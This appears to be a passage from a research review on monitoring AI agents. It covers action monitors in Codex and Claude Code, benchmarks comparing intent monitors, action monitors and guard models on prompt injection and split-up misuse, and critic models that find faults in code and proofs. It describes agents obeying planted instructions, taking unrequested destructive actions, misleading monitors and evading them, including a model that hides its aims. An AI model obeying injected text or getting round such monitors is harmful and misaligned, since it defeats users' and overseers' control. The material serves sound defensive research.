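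The researchers had people label 324 proposed actions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best monitor, agreed with the labels on 79.9% of them. It was right about all 49 actions from ordinary tasks but only half of the 58 from tasks the researchers had altered to make an unsafe shortcut tempting. In one altered task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, but the browser's history also contains visits to other sites. Deleting the whole history completes the task but destroys records the user didn't mention. To catch this, the monitor has to work out both what the deletion will remove and what the user asked to delete.

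Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also ran 45 altered tasks from start to finish, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent and Gemini as the monitor. When the monitor blocked an action, it gave a reason, and the agent could retry up to twice.

| | Completed safely | Completed unsafely | Stopped after retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 28 | 17 | 0 |
| With monitor | 28 | 15 | 2 |

The monitor turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. In the remaining 15 unsafe runs, the monitor allowed the harmful action, so the agent never received a reason to reconsider. At OpenAI, Codex's agent found an acceptable way forward after more than half of its denials, but that figure excludes requests the reviewer allowed. The models in OSGuard date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

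Chen and colleagues treat asking the user as a separate verdict. Their small trained model, Safety Sentry, is meant to ask when an action is acceptable in itself but something important is unsettled, for example when a payment lacks an amount, an instruction came second-hand, or a file name matches two files. It should also ask before any single step with major irreversible effects, even if the user has authorised it. It should refuse some actions, such as stealing credentials or wiping audit records, whatever the user wants. It should ask about the branch deletion, because "old branches" could mean several sets of branches.

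The model assigns probabilities to executing, asking and refusing, written p(E), p(A) and p(R). If refusing is the most likely verdict, it refuses. Otherwise it computes:

q = p(E) / [p(E) + p(A)]

It executes the action if q is at least as high as a chosen threshold and otherwise asks the user. If p(E) is 0.5, p(A) is 0.3 and p(R) is 0.2, then q is 0.625, so the model asks at a threshold of 0.68 and executes at 0.5. A developer can therefore make the monitor more cautious by raising the threshold, without retraining it or weakening its refusals. The threshold that best balanced needless questions against missed ones was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system.

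General-purpose models struggled to judge when to ask. Chen and colleagues tested ten leading models, and nine had their lowest F1 score on the "ask" verdict. Claude Opus 4.7 executed about 15% of the actions that called for a question, GPT-5.5 27% and DeepSeek-V3 58%. Safety Sentry executed only 5%, but it was trained on labels from the same researchers, so it had learned their view of when to ask. On an email service absent from its training, its lead over Opus 4.7 in overall accuracy shrank from 18 percentage points to less than 5.

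A question also helps only if the user thinks about the answer. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve nearly every permission request but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, though this may be because plans contain more to object to. Still, "Which of these six branches should I delete?" seems more likely to get a considered answer than a request to approve a command.

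### What these monitors cannot guarantee

Both monitors are language models, and neither company promises that its monitor will always judge correctly. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands the user had not authorized. Anthropic warned in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that its monitor might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous or when it knew too little about the user's systems.

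Fixed rules are more predictable than a monitor but cruder. A user can write a rule that makes Claude Code ask before running any command that begins with `git push`, and the software applies it before the monitor is involved. But the rule matches only text, so it doesn't catch the same push written as `git -C project push`. A monitor that judges commands by their effect can catch both versions, though it can also misjudge either one.

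Auto-review is also limited to requests to leave the sandbox. An agent needs no permission to delete the only copy of a draft in a folder it may edit, so the reviewer never runs. Auto mode does review shell commands inside the project folder, and its rules forbid irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session.

In auto mode, edits to project files skip the monitor, so an agent could change a deployment script to send out a password the next time somebody runs it. Auto mode is meant to catch such a change later, when the agent records it in version control or pushes it to a server.

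Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on Auto-review to stop a model that hides its aims. Such a model could act inside the sandbox or submit a request that looks harmless. They recommend additional checks, including monitoring the model's reasoning.

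## Filters and action monitors tested on the same transcripts

Developers usually test content filters on texts and action monitors on actions, which makes the scores hard to compare. The closest direct comparison is *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (October 2026), in which Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi ran 17 monitor configurations on the same collection of about 6,200 agent transcripts. Fourteen used general-purpose models with different instructions, and three used the guard models Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard.

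### Two kinds of misuse

In the first kind of misuse, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. The researchers took 582 harmful series of requests and 583 harmless ones from an earlier dataset. Gemma 4, a Google model, played the agent and simulated the results of its tool calls. Another 582 transcripts mix unrelated harmless requests into the harmful series.

The second kind is prompt injection. The researchers started from recorded runs in AgentDojo, a test environment where agents handle email, banking, travel and workplace chat, and where some tool results contain planted instructions. Gemma continued each run from the point where the agent reads the planted instruction. The agent obeys it in 1,881 transcripts and ignores it in 947. In the collection's other 1,644 transcripts, the agent refuses to continue with a split-up request.

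### The harm window

Many tests give a monitor credit for flagging a harmful transcript at any point, even if the flag is useless. In one of the transcripts, a user leads an agent through the theft of a fictional company's financial data, one request at a time. By message 24, the agent has looked up the staff portal, drafted an email to trick employees into revealing their passwords, and opened an email account. At message 25, it sets out to send the email. It then collects the passwords, logs in and, at message 68, mails the stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 1 would stop the agent before it had done anything wrong, while a flag at message 71 would come after the agent had sent the data.

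Pramod and colleagues therefore define a harm window. Write E for the first message in which the agent commits to a harmful step, X for the action that carries out the overall goal, and t for the message at which the monitor first flags the transcript. The flag is in time if:

E ≤ t ≤ X

In the example, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. Drafting the email falls outside it because a draft harms nobody until someone sends it. The median window is 10 messages long for split-up requests but only 2 for prompt injection, where the agent typically announces the planted task and then carries it out.

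### Asking about the conversation or about the action

The most useful comparison is between the intent monitor and the action monitor. Both are Gemma 4 with a prompt, and both read the whole conversation up to the current message. The intent monitor rates how malicious the tasks are taken together, while the action monitor rates only what the agent is doing now and treats the rest as background.

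On split-up requests, the two monitors performed almost equally, with an AUC of 0.960 for the intent monitor and 0.952 for the action monitor. On prompt injection, the intent monitor scored 0.521, barely better than guessing, while the action monitor scored 0.985. The action monitor did better with all nine models that ran both monitors on prompt injection. Its AUC ranged from 0.814 to 0.992, and the intent monitor's ranged from 0.504 to 0.711.

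The intent monitor is a prompted model rather than a commercial filter, but like a filter, it focuses on what a text contains. It failed because every prompt-injection transcript contains a planted instruction, including the harmless transcripts in which the agent ignores it. The monitor gave 63% of those harmless transcripts the highest possible score, so any threshold that caught attacks would also flag at least 63% of the harmless ones.

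The test favours action monitors to some extent, because it counts an attack as harmless if the agent ignored it. A monitor meant to detect attempted attacks would be right to flag such an attack. But the researchers' definition makes sense for deciding whether to stop the agent, because otherwise an outsider could halt anyone's agent by planting a suspicious sentence on a web page.

Changing the question also helped more than asking the monitor to reason step by step. With Gemma, one of the simpler intent prompts scored 0.511 on prompt injection. Step-by-step reasoning raised this to 0.585, while showing the monitor the agent's messages and asking about its latest action raised it to 0.852.

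The action monitor scored lower when it read only the agent's latest message instead of the whole conversation, at 0.904 on split-up requests and 0.921 on prompt injection. Its score also depended on the model used. When it read the whole conversation, it scored 0.814 on prompt injection with the smallest model tested and 0.984 with a larger model from the same family.

### Guard models on the same transcripts

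The ready-made filters did fairly well on split-up requests, with an AUC of 0.913 for Llama Guard 4 and 0.897 for Qwen3Guard. On prompt injection, their AUCs fell to 0.803 and 0.634. The next table gives the share of harmful transcripts that each monitor caught when it could flag at most 10% of harmless ones. The monitors in the first three rows use Gemma 4, and the column for split-up requests leaves out transcripts with unrelated requests mixed in.

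| Monitor | Split-up requests caught | Prompt injections caught |
|---|---|---|
| Intent, whole conversation | 97.5% | Cannot meet the 10% limit |
| Action, whole conversation | 95.3% | 99.7% |
| Action, latest message only | 80.7% | 81.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 83.4% | 49.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 with the researchers' categories | 89.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 69.3% | 24.2% |

Replacing Llama Guard 4's categories with a list written for this benchmark helped a little on split-up requests but left its AUC on prompt injection unchanged. Pramod and colleagues explain that none of the categories describes an agent acting on an instruction its user never gave. For example, a payment to a stranger's account that the user never requested can otherwise be an ordinary payment.

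Still, both guard models did better on prompt injection than Gemma's intent monitor, probably because the researchers had them judge the transcript at each of the agent's messages, so the agent's own behaviour affected the verdict. A content filter that reads an agent's output can therefore catch some of these faults, though far fewer than an action monitor.

The guards' catch rates also depend on the threshold for flagging a transcript. Pramod and colleagues used each guard's estimated probability that a transcript was unsafe and set the threshold to allow 10% false alarms. A developer who uses the guard's usual verdict may get quite different results.

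### Early flags and refused requests

Monitors that judged actions still often flagged split-up requests at the wrong time. The four Gemma action monitors placed their first flag inside the harm window in only 33% to 50% of harmful transcripts, and nearly all their other flags came too early. On prompt injection, the full-context action monitor placed its first flag inside the window in 95% of harmful transcripts.

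Those early flags were rarely baseless. The researchers examined 21 of them and found that 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting the deceptive email or searching for a target's login details. For two more, the label marking the first harmful step was a little late. Only one was a clear mistake, where the monitor flagged the agent for reading its operator's mailbox. A company might want to stop an agent that is drafting such an email, so the 33% to 50% figure understates how useful these monitors are.

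In another respect, the range is too generous, because the researchers chose each threshold on the same transcripts they used to score the monitors. When they set thresholds on separate harmless transcripts, the full-context action monitor's share of timely flags fell from 43% to 21%.

The intent monitor's timing score was still lower, at 17%, largely because of the counting method. The monitor often flagged the user's request one message before the agent acted on it, which counted as too early. When the researchers counted only flags on the agent's messages, its score rose to 41%. The action monitor is therefore much better at telling an obeyed injection from an ignored one, but little better at timing.

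To test how monitors handle refusals, the researchers cut harmful transcripts off just before the agent's first harmful step and had the agent refuse instead. On most models, the action monitors flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts, well above the 10% limit for ordinary harmless ones. They almost never flagged the refusal itself, but they had already flagged the preparation before it.

The intent monitor flagged 82% to 99% of the transcripts on nine of the ten models that ran it. On most models, it also rated the refusals at 8 or more out of 10. If an agent declines because a series of requests looks like fraud, its explanation reads like further evidence of fraud. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard handled the refusals better, rating them safe. They flagged 30% to 36% of the transcripts, again because of earlier messages.

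Whether these flags are errors depends on what they trigger. A report to a human reviewer may be worthwhile, since the user was attempting something harmful, but blocking the agent would not prevent any harm because it was about to refuse anyway.

### The limits of synthetic transcripts

One model, Gemma, wrote all the transcripts, except for the user requests and recorded openings taken from earlier datasets. Real tools might return messier results, and real agents might state their intentions less clearly. The main result held when nine other models served as monitors, so it doesn't depend on Gemma judging its own work, but they all judged the same transcripts.

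Gemma also knew the harmful goal when it wrote the agent's side of the split-up requests, which could have left clues for a monitor. The researchers had Gemma rewrite 50 transcripts without telling it the goal. The intent monitor's AUC over the first eight messages fell only from 0.885 to 0.881, so any such clues seem unimportant.

The timing results are less reliable than the AUCs because they depend on exactly where the harm window begins. Claude Opus 5 chose that point for the split-up requests. When an OpenAI model labelled 40 of the same transcripts, it picked the same message as Claude in only 27.

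A 10% false-alarm limit is also very loose for a system that monitors everyday work. The researchers considered a 2% limit, but Gemma had no threshold that met it in five of the six combinations of main monitor and type of misuse. This was partly because the monitors gave their highest score to too many harmless transcripts.

Finally, the attackers in these transcripts can't adapt to the monitor. The researchers had Gemma reword flagged transcripts while keeping the harmful actions, and the reworded versions evaded the monitor in at most 5 of 40 cases. An attacker who controls the agent's actions can evade monitors far more often. Pramod and colleagues cite SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of 40 attacks designed to evade monitors, in which a monitor running on Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials. High scores on a fixed set of transcripts are therefore weak evidence that a monitor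 can resist a determined attacker.

### The same gap in other tests

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) found a similar gap when testing Llama Guard 3, an earlier guard model from Meta, on different data. On 60 tool calls written for the study, the model flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the acceptable calls. On tasks from AgentDojo, it flagged 54% of the attackers' goals and 10% of the users' tasks.

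The AgentDojo items were instructions without the surrounding tool calls or conversation. Many attackers' goals are ordinary requests when read alone, so even a perfect judge might not be able to classify them correctly. The 54% therefore measures how often an attacker's goal looks bad by itself, which is roughly what a content filter checks.

Ray ran a second test to see whether models can use the missing context. He took 123 tool calls from AgentDojo and presented each one twice with identical wording, once with the instruction coming from the user and once with it coming from an untrusted tool result. A monitor that sees only the call would score 0.5, no better than chance.

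A small general-purpose model with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 0.5, one with 3 billion scored 0.561, and one with 7 billion scored 0.967. The test was easier than following a long session because it stated the source of each instruction. But the results show that a fairly small model can base its verdict on who gave an instruction when it has that information.

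*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from agent transcripts that covers 12 categories of risk. These include security threats, such as prompt injection and privacy leaks, and operating faults, such as invented details or a mismatch between a tool call and the tool's description. General-purpose models did better than specialised guard models, and larger models were not always more accurate.

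*TraceSafe* attributes much of the difference between guards to how well they read the structured data in tool calls. Pramod and colleagues doubt this explanation because changing the layout of the transcripts hardly affected their guard models. This is only weak evidence against it, since they changed how messages were grouped into turns and did not test how well the guards read tool calls.

*Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) reports a more precise test, using pairs of transcripts from *TraceSafe* with identical messages and final actions. The only difference was that one version left out part of the description of the tool the agent called, so the agent made the same call without the information that should have supported it. Three guard models ranked these pairs at or below chance. On pairs that differed in harmful content, the same guards gave the harmful version the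 higher score more than 70% of the time.

The guards' internal numbers did contain the distinction, since a simple formula applied to them ranked up to 94% of the tool pairs correctly. The pattern that separated the two members of each pair was almost unrelated to the pattern for harmful content, so a guard can get better at recognising one without improving at the other. The pairs test only for a mismatch with the tool's description, not for whether the user gave permission.

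Jiao and Anderson then trained a probe on a general-purpose model's activations and compared it with the guards on six sets of agent transcripts. They scored each by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe transcripts. Qwen3Guard averaged 38.4 out of 100, Llama Guard 3 averaged 52.2, and AgentDoG, a guard built for agent transcripts, averaged 62.3. The probe averaged 80.7. But when they left each test's own data out of the training, the probe averaged 62.6 and AgentDoG 61.1. Most of the probe's lead therefore came from training on similar examples and would probably not appear on a new kind of task.

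### Safe text and unsafe tool calls

*RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) tested whether agents that write safe text also act safely, in which case a text check might be enough. It used 400 tool-use scenarios and four models. One check rated the agent's text and stopped the tool call if the text failed. Another rated the proposed tool call itself. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent carried out an unsafe tool call.

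| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 8.0 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 10.6 |
| Check on text | 7.2 | 14.0 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Check on tool call | 5.2 | 13.2 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 |

On average, the two checks did about equally well, and the small difference between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.744). Their false-alarm rates were also close, at 2.0% for text and 2.2% for tool calls. So the study does not show that checking tool calls is better overall.

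However, the results varied by model, which the average doesn't show. When Claude refused in its text, it usually made no tool call either, so the text check worked very well. For the other three models, Verma and colleagues found that safe text was a poor predictor of safe tool calls. Across those three, the text check lowered the average unsafe rate from 11.5% to 10.0%, and the tool-call check lowered it to 8.0%. This is weaker evidence than a planned comparison because Claude was excluded after its result was known.

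Developers can't rely on better text as a sign that a model's actions are safer. GPT-5.3 failed a general evaluation of its written answers less often than GPT-5.2 (9.4% compared with 17.0%), but it carried out twice as many unsafe tool calls. The evaluation covered qualities such as reliability and fairness as well as safety, so the two results measure different things. Verma and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.3 may use tools more readily because OpenAI designed it for coding agents.

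In 1,600 runs without a check, only one agent refused in its text while making an unsafe call. In most failures, therefore, the text contained no refusal for a text check to detect.

### Using a filter and an action monitor together

A developer can run both kinds of check. Claude Code's auto mode also has a filter on incoming material, which Anthropic calls a prompt-injection probe. It scans files, web pages and command output before the agent reads them. If some of the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the filter still passes the material on, but adds a warning to treat it with suspicion and return to the user's request.

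Suppose a web page contains an instruction for the agent to send the project's secret keys to an outside address. The filter may detect the trick and warn the agent. If the agent obeys anyway, the action monitor receives the user's messages and the proposed command but not the web page, so the attacker's wording can't influence it. The monitor can block the command because the user never asked to send the keys anywhere. To succeed, the attack has to control the agent and produce an action that looks safe and authorised.

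As a hypothetical example, suppose the filter recognises 80% of planted instructions and warns the agent, which obeys 2% of instructions with a warning and 10% without one. The agent then obeys 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6% of them. If the action monitor misses 20% of the resulting actions, about 0.7% of attacks succeed, compared with 10% without either layer. The real benefit could be smaller, because the attacks that get past the filter and the agent may be those that ask for something close to the user's own task. Anthropic's account reports tests of the action monitor but not of the filter or of the two together.

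The benchmark results support using the filter to warn the agent rather than stop it. A planted instruction shows that someone attempted an attack, but agents often ignore such instructions. An unnecessary warning does little harm, but a filter that stopped work at every suspicious web page would block many agents that were behaving properly.

A content filter should also catch text that is harmful in itself, such as working instructions for a weapon. For an agent, the filter should check the files and emails the agent writes as well as its replies to the user. The action monitor should check deletions, payments, uploads and messages. It should also be responsible for stopping an agent after a planted instruction has succeeded, since the guard models caught only about a quarter to a half of those cases.

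Either a filter or an action monitor can detect a harmful goal split across one conversation if it reads the whole conversation. A filter may need less compute, because even the smallest model in the benchmark, with 2 billion parameters, had an AUC of 0.941 when prompted to judge intent. Its flags are better sent to a human reviewer than used for automatic blocking, because intent monitors often flag requests that the agent goes on to refuse.

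An agent can also split up a task and give each piece to a different agent, so that none of those agents' transcripts reveals the goal. Pramod and colleagues point out that the first agent's transcript contains every piece, which makes it the natural one to monitor.

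## Critics that must state a fault and support it

Auto mode and Auto-review give a reason when they block an action, but the block takes effect whether or not the reason is true. A critic, by contrast, must name a specific fault and give grounds that a judge can check. The judge, which may be a person, another model or a fixed rule, then decides what happens to the action.

### Three stances towards an action

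A monitor can act as a neutral assessor, a sceptic or an opponent. A neutral assessor weighs the evidence and estimates how likely the action is to be faulty. A sceptic starts by doubting the action and accepts it only once something resolves that doubt. An opponent must make the best case against the action, regardless of its own assessment.

Auditors have a duty of "professional scepticism", and researchers disagree about what it requires. Some think an auditor should be neutral, assuming neither honesty nor dishonesty and waiting for enough evidence before reaching a conclusion. Others favour presumptive doubt, which means assuming that something may be wrong until the evidence shows otherwise. The accounting researcher Mark Nelson leaned towards presumptive doubt in his 2009 review of this work. Neither view requires an auditor to argue that the accounts are false, as an opponent would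 have to.

The stances differ most when evidence is missing. Suppose an agent is about to pay a supplier's invoice and there is no purchase order on file. If many sound payments lack an order, a neutral assessor barely changes its estimate of whether this one is sound. A sceptic holds the payment until somebody produces the order. An opponent looks for a case against the payment and may find only that the order is missing. If the judge requires a demonstrated fault, the payment then goes through. An opponent can therefore let through an action that a sceptic would have stopped, even though its stance sounds like the strictest of the three.

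In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 propose results in economic theory and used OpenAI's Codex as an opponent, with instructions to break them. Codex overturned three claims that Koren had at first believed, but it also raised many false objections, such as treating standard conventions as errors. The valid objections gave a concrete counterexample or identified a particular step that didn't follow, and Koren checked each objection himself before accepting it. The test covered one problem and one pair of models, and the mathematics remains unverified, so it shows that an opponent can catch real mistakes but not how often.

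### What counts as a refutation

A refutation is a specific claim of fault with evidence that someone else can check. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, give an exact form of the idea. A claim states that every input x that meets some conditions H also has a property P:

H(x) ⟹ P(x)

A counterexample is an input x* for which H(x*) is true and P(x*) is false. If the claim is that a program solves a problem, H means the input obeys the problem's limits and P means the program's output is right. The judge doesn't have to trust the critic, because it can run the program on x* and compare the output with that of a correct program.

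Critics can also refute actions other than writing code. If an agent is about to pay an invoice, a critic might point out that the invoice gives an account number ending in 4417 while the payment goes to one ending in 9902. The judge can check this just by opening two records.

A suspicion score of 0.8 gives the judge nothing to check about a particular action. Someone could review many actions with that score to find out whether about 80% of them were faulty, but the score wouldn't show which ones. One advantage of a score is that a monitor can use it to report a suspicion it can't support with evidence.

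Some systems for writing formal proofs distinguish between claiming a fault and proving it. In *Maestro* (2026), a model working on a proof may claim that the statement it has to prove is false. The system accepts this only if the claim comes with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Otherwise, it reports the claim as unverified.

Outside mathematics, the check can be wrong. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a model's reasoning by turning it into a program, altering the question and comparing the program's output with the model's new answer. A mismatch could mean that the reasoning was faulty, but the model answered only 28.6% of the altered questions correctly, so the error was often in the new answer. The test supported 54.5% of correct pieces of reasoning and 16.4% of wrong ones. The researchers therefore counted a match in an answer's favour but did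 not count a mismatch against it.

### When the search finds nothing

A valid refutation shows that an action is faulty. But a critic can miss a fault by looking in the wrong place, so its failure to refute an action doesn't show that the action is sound.

One tool in *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) searches a program's possible runs, up to a fixed length, for one that breaks the specification. Finding such a run counts as a refutation. Every other outcome counts as an abstention, even when the search finishes without finding a problem, because a longer run might still fail.

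How much a clean search should reassure anyone depends on how good the critic is. Write b for the base rate of faults and r for the share of faulty actions in which the critic finds a real fault. Suppose also that the judge throws out every invented fault. The chance that an action is faulty after the critic has found nothing is then:

b(1 − r) / (1 − br)

If 10% of actions are faulty and the critic finds 90% of the faults, a search that finds no fault lowers the chance that the action is faulty from 10% to about 1.1%. If the critic finds only 9% of the faults, the chance is still about 9.2%. In practice r, the share of faults the critic finds, is hard to know, because developers can measure it only on faults that somebody has already found.

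Searching repeatedly for faults can help. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes and checks mathematical proofs. On the hardest competition problems, the system kept revising its proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or it ran out of rounds. For the problems that human experts graded as fully solved, the proof had passed all 64. This is good evidence that, in mathematics, a proof is more likely to be correct if repeated checks find no fault. But if the model can't recognise a certain kind of mistake, later checks are no more likely to catch it than the first.

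### Early critics and the faults they invented

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to criticise summaries, using human-written examples. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and its critique was that the setting was actually a video game.

To test whether such critiques helped, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, subtle flaw. Other people then looked for faults, and they found the planted flaw 45% of the time with eight critiques from the model and 27% without them. The people who wrote the flawed summaries judged 71% of the criticisms valid when the reviewers had the model's help and 73% when they didn't. The help therefore didn't noticeably lower the quality of the criticism, but they judged more than a quarter of it invalid either way.

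When asked for a critique, the model had to produce one even if the summary was perfect. A separate score estimated whether there was anything to criticise. Saunders and colleagues also warn that a misleading critique of a good answer can look just like a good critique of a poor one.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used those rankings to train the critic. Knowing the bug made ranking easier, because a contractor could see at once whether a critique had found it.

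CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs.

One of CriticGPT's critiques shows both the strength and the weakness of the method. The program under review was supposed to open files only inside the folder `/safedir`, but it only checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT identified that a folder with a similar name would pass, which anyone can confirm by trying a path such as `/safedir2/passwords.txt`. But the critique also included a warning that opening the file only for reading might create vulnerabilities, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that it overstated the lesser issues.

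CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Its longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. People working with CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than it did alone, but more than people working without it. The researchers also ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, contractors substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for a second contractor working without critiques. The critic was therefore useful, but about three-quarters of its claims were wrong or didn't matter much.

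Training can encourage a critic to invent faults. Shao and colleagues first rewarded their proof checker for matching the score that experts had given a proof. With s for the experts' score and s′ for the checker's, the reward was:

1 − |s′ − s|

If the experts scored a proof 0, the checker earned the full reward by also giving 0, even if the error it described didn't exist. The researchers therefore trained a second model to judge whether the stated errors were real and justified the score, and multiplied the reward by its rating. The average quality of the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The second model also supplied those quality ratings, so some of the gain may come from the checker learning to write analyses that the second model rates highly.

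### Scoring a fault and stating it

Saunders and colleagues suspected that models can detect more faults than they can describe. They compared two ways of choosing between two summaries. One used the model's own scores, and the other used people's judgments of how valid and severe the model's critiques were. The scores led to better choices, and the gap didn't shrink in larger models. The model may have detected faults that its critiques left out, but the researchers also suggest that it may have recognised the writing style of people whose summaries tended to be poor. On simple addition and reading-comprehension tasks, the critiques did better than the scores.

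In their work on CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to score whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the tenth of cases where the classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still found the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A developer who used only the classifier's score would have missed those bugs.

Later models could also be better at detecting an error than at locating it. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), Pandit, Xu and colleagues had mathematicians grade every step of 200 solutions that leading models had written to olympiad-level problems. The best checker, GPT-5, scored 89.7% on judging whether a whole solution was correct and 70.6% on finding the first wrong step. Both figures average its accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions. Some drop is inevitable, since guessing one step among many is harder than guessing yes or no. The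 drop still matters for a critic, because a judge can't do much with a claim that doesn't locate the error.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

CriticGPT worked on short pieces of code and couldn't look at other files. The reviewer that OpenAI built into Codex examines pull requests, which are proposed code changes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), the reviewer compares a change's stated purpose with what the change does, follows its connections to other code, and runs the program and its tests.

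*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains why its reviewer can run code and has access to the whole repository (the project's full collection of files). Most earlier reviewers received only the changed lines, perhaps with a little of the surrounding code. That is fast, but it leaves out how the change interacts with the rest of the project. With repository access and the ability to run code, GPT-5 caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved the results again.

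The same change probably improved both because the extra access gives the reviewer evidence instead of moving its threshold for complaining. Moving the threshold usually catches more faults only by producing more complaints. Suppose a change makes a function return nothing when a customer has no address. The changed lines may look fine, and only by searching the repository does the reviewer find that the billing code crashes when it gets nothing back. In another project, the reviewer might find through the same search that all the code already handles a missing address, and drop its complaint. Running the code can settle either case.

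OpenAI also chose to miss some faults in return for fewer false alarms. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Across OpenAI's own engineering work, authors changed the code in response to 52.7% of comments.

These figures are only a rough measure of how often the reviewer is right, because a developer may make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer or leave a real but minor fault alone. The lower figure for code that Codex wrote could mean that the reviewer is worse at judging it, or that developers care less about code they didn't write. Trębacz and colleagues consider the two rates similar enough to suggest that the reviewer isn't more lenient toward its own model's work.

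Other reviewers have had comparable success. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied about 53,000 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex on public Python projects. It counted a comment as accepted if a developer marked the discussion as resolved or replied that they had dealt with the problem, and 71% of the comments were accepted. This is a looser test than OpenAI's, because a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing anything. In a sample of rejected comments with replies, the most common explanations were that the suggestion was wrong or that the developer had designed the code that way on purpose. Only about 7% of the unresolved comments had any reply, so the reasons for rejecting the rest may be different.

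The system Anthropic announced in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* finds possible faults and confirms them in separate steps. Several agents search a pull request in parallel. According to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation, each agent looks for a different kind of problem, and a later step checks the suspected faults against what the code actually does. Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, though some may ignore a wrong finding without marking it.

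Neither company treats a review without comments as approval. Anthropic's reviewer leaves approval to a person, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to see such a review as a guarantee of safety.

### Is refuting cheaper than producing?

If a critic needs much less computing than the agent it checks, it becomes practical to check everything the agent does. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the usual argument for why checking takes less. A model has to search among a vast number of possibilities to produce a good answer, but it only has to examine a single answer to check it. Anyone who can check answers can also produce them by trying one candidate after another, so the difference between the two tasks is the computing needed for the search. Whether a clever method can always avoid that search is the unsolved P versus NP question.

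This argument supports judges that need little compute better than it supports critics that need little compute. The judge can quickly check a failing input by running the program on it, but the critic must first find that input, perhaps among billions, which is also a search. Shao and colleagues likewise found that confirming a stated error in a proof is easier than finding one.

Trębacz and colleagues argue that finding faults in code also usually takes little computing, because a reviewer can form a few specific suspicions and test them. To measure this, they collected faults that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then varied how much computing a newer reviewer could use. The newer reviewer found a large share of the serious faults with a small fraction of the computing that went into writing the code. Extra computing mostly reduced false alarms.

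At every budget, the reviewer found fewer of the known faults in code that Codex had written, and its performance on that code fell faster as the budget shrank. This matters for agent monitoring, where the reviewer has to check code that an agent wrote.

The test also covered only known faults, all of which an earlier model had found, so they were of a kind that such models can find. If the new reviewer used its larger budget to find a different fault, the test provided no way to check whether it was right. The test therefore shows that finding a typical fault can take few resources, but it provides little evidence about faults that every reviewer has missed.

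Sinha and colleagues gave models harder cases, 324 incorrect programs from programming contests, and asked for an input that would make each one fail. They left out programs that random inputs could break, and favoured ones that had passed the contest's own tests before a human rival found a flaw. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model overall, found such an input for fewer than 9% of the programs, although, judging by its contest rating, it could solve about 48% of the problems itself. Giving it a correct program for comparison raised its success rate only to 9.3%.

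The models in that test date from early 2025, and current ones are far better at programming, so the 9% figure is out of date. Training also improves the ability. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) trained one model to propose counterexamples to mathematical statements and another to prove that they work, and the pair did substantially better than untrained models. However, *Selection Without Signal, Recovery Through Expression* (2026) found that having small models try to refute their own code did not make the code they chose more accurate. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes research in which models were better at producing answers than at checking them.

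These results are consistent if most faults are easy to find and a minority are very hard. OpenAI tested its reviewer on faults that were already known, while Sinha and colleagues removed the easy ones. McAleese and colleagues had the same difficulty with contest code. They had sampled many solutions to get a correct one for each hard problem, and a critic that made a single attempt couldn't find the bugs in the others. They suspected that the critic needed more computing to find them.

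A review can be too slow for an action monitor even if it costs less than the work it checks. Anthropic's code review takes about 20 minutes on average and generally costs $15 to $25. That may be a good price for reviewing a large change to a company's software, but 20 minutes is too long to wait before each of an agent's commands.

### Later harm and unstated wishes

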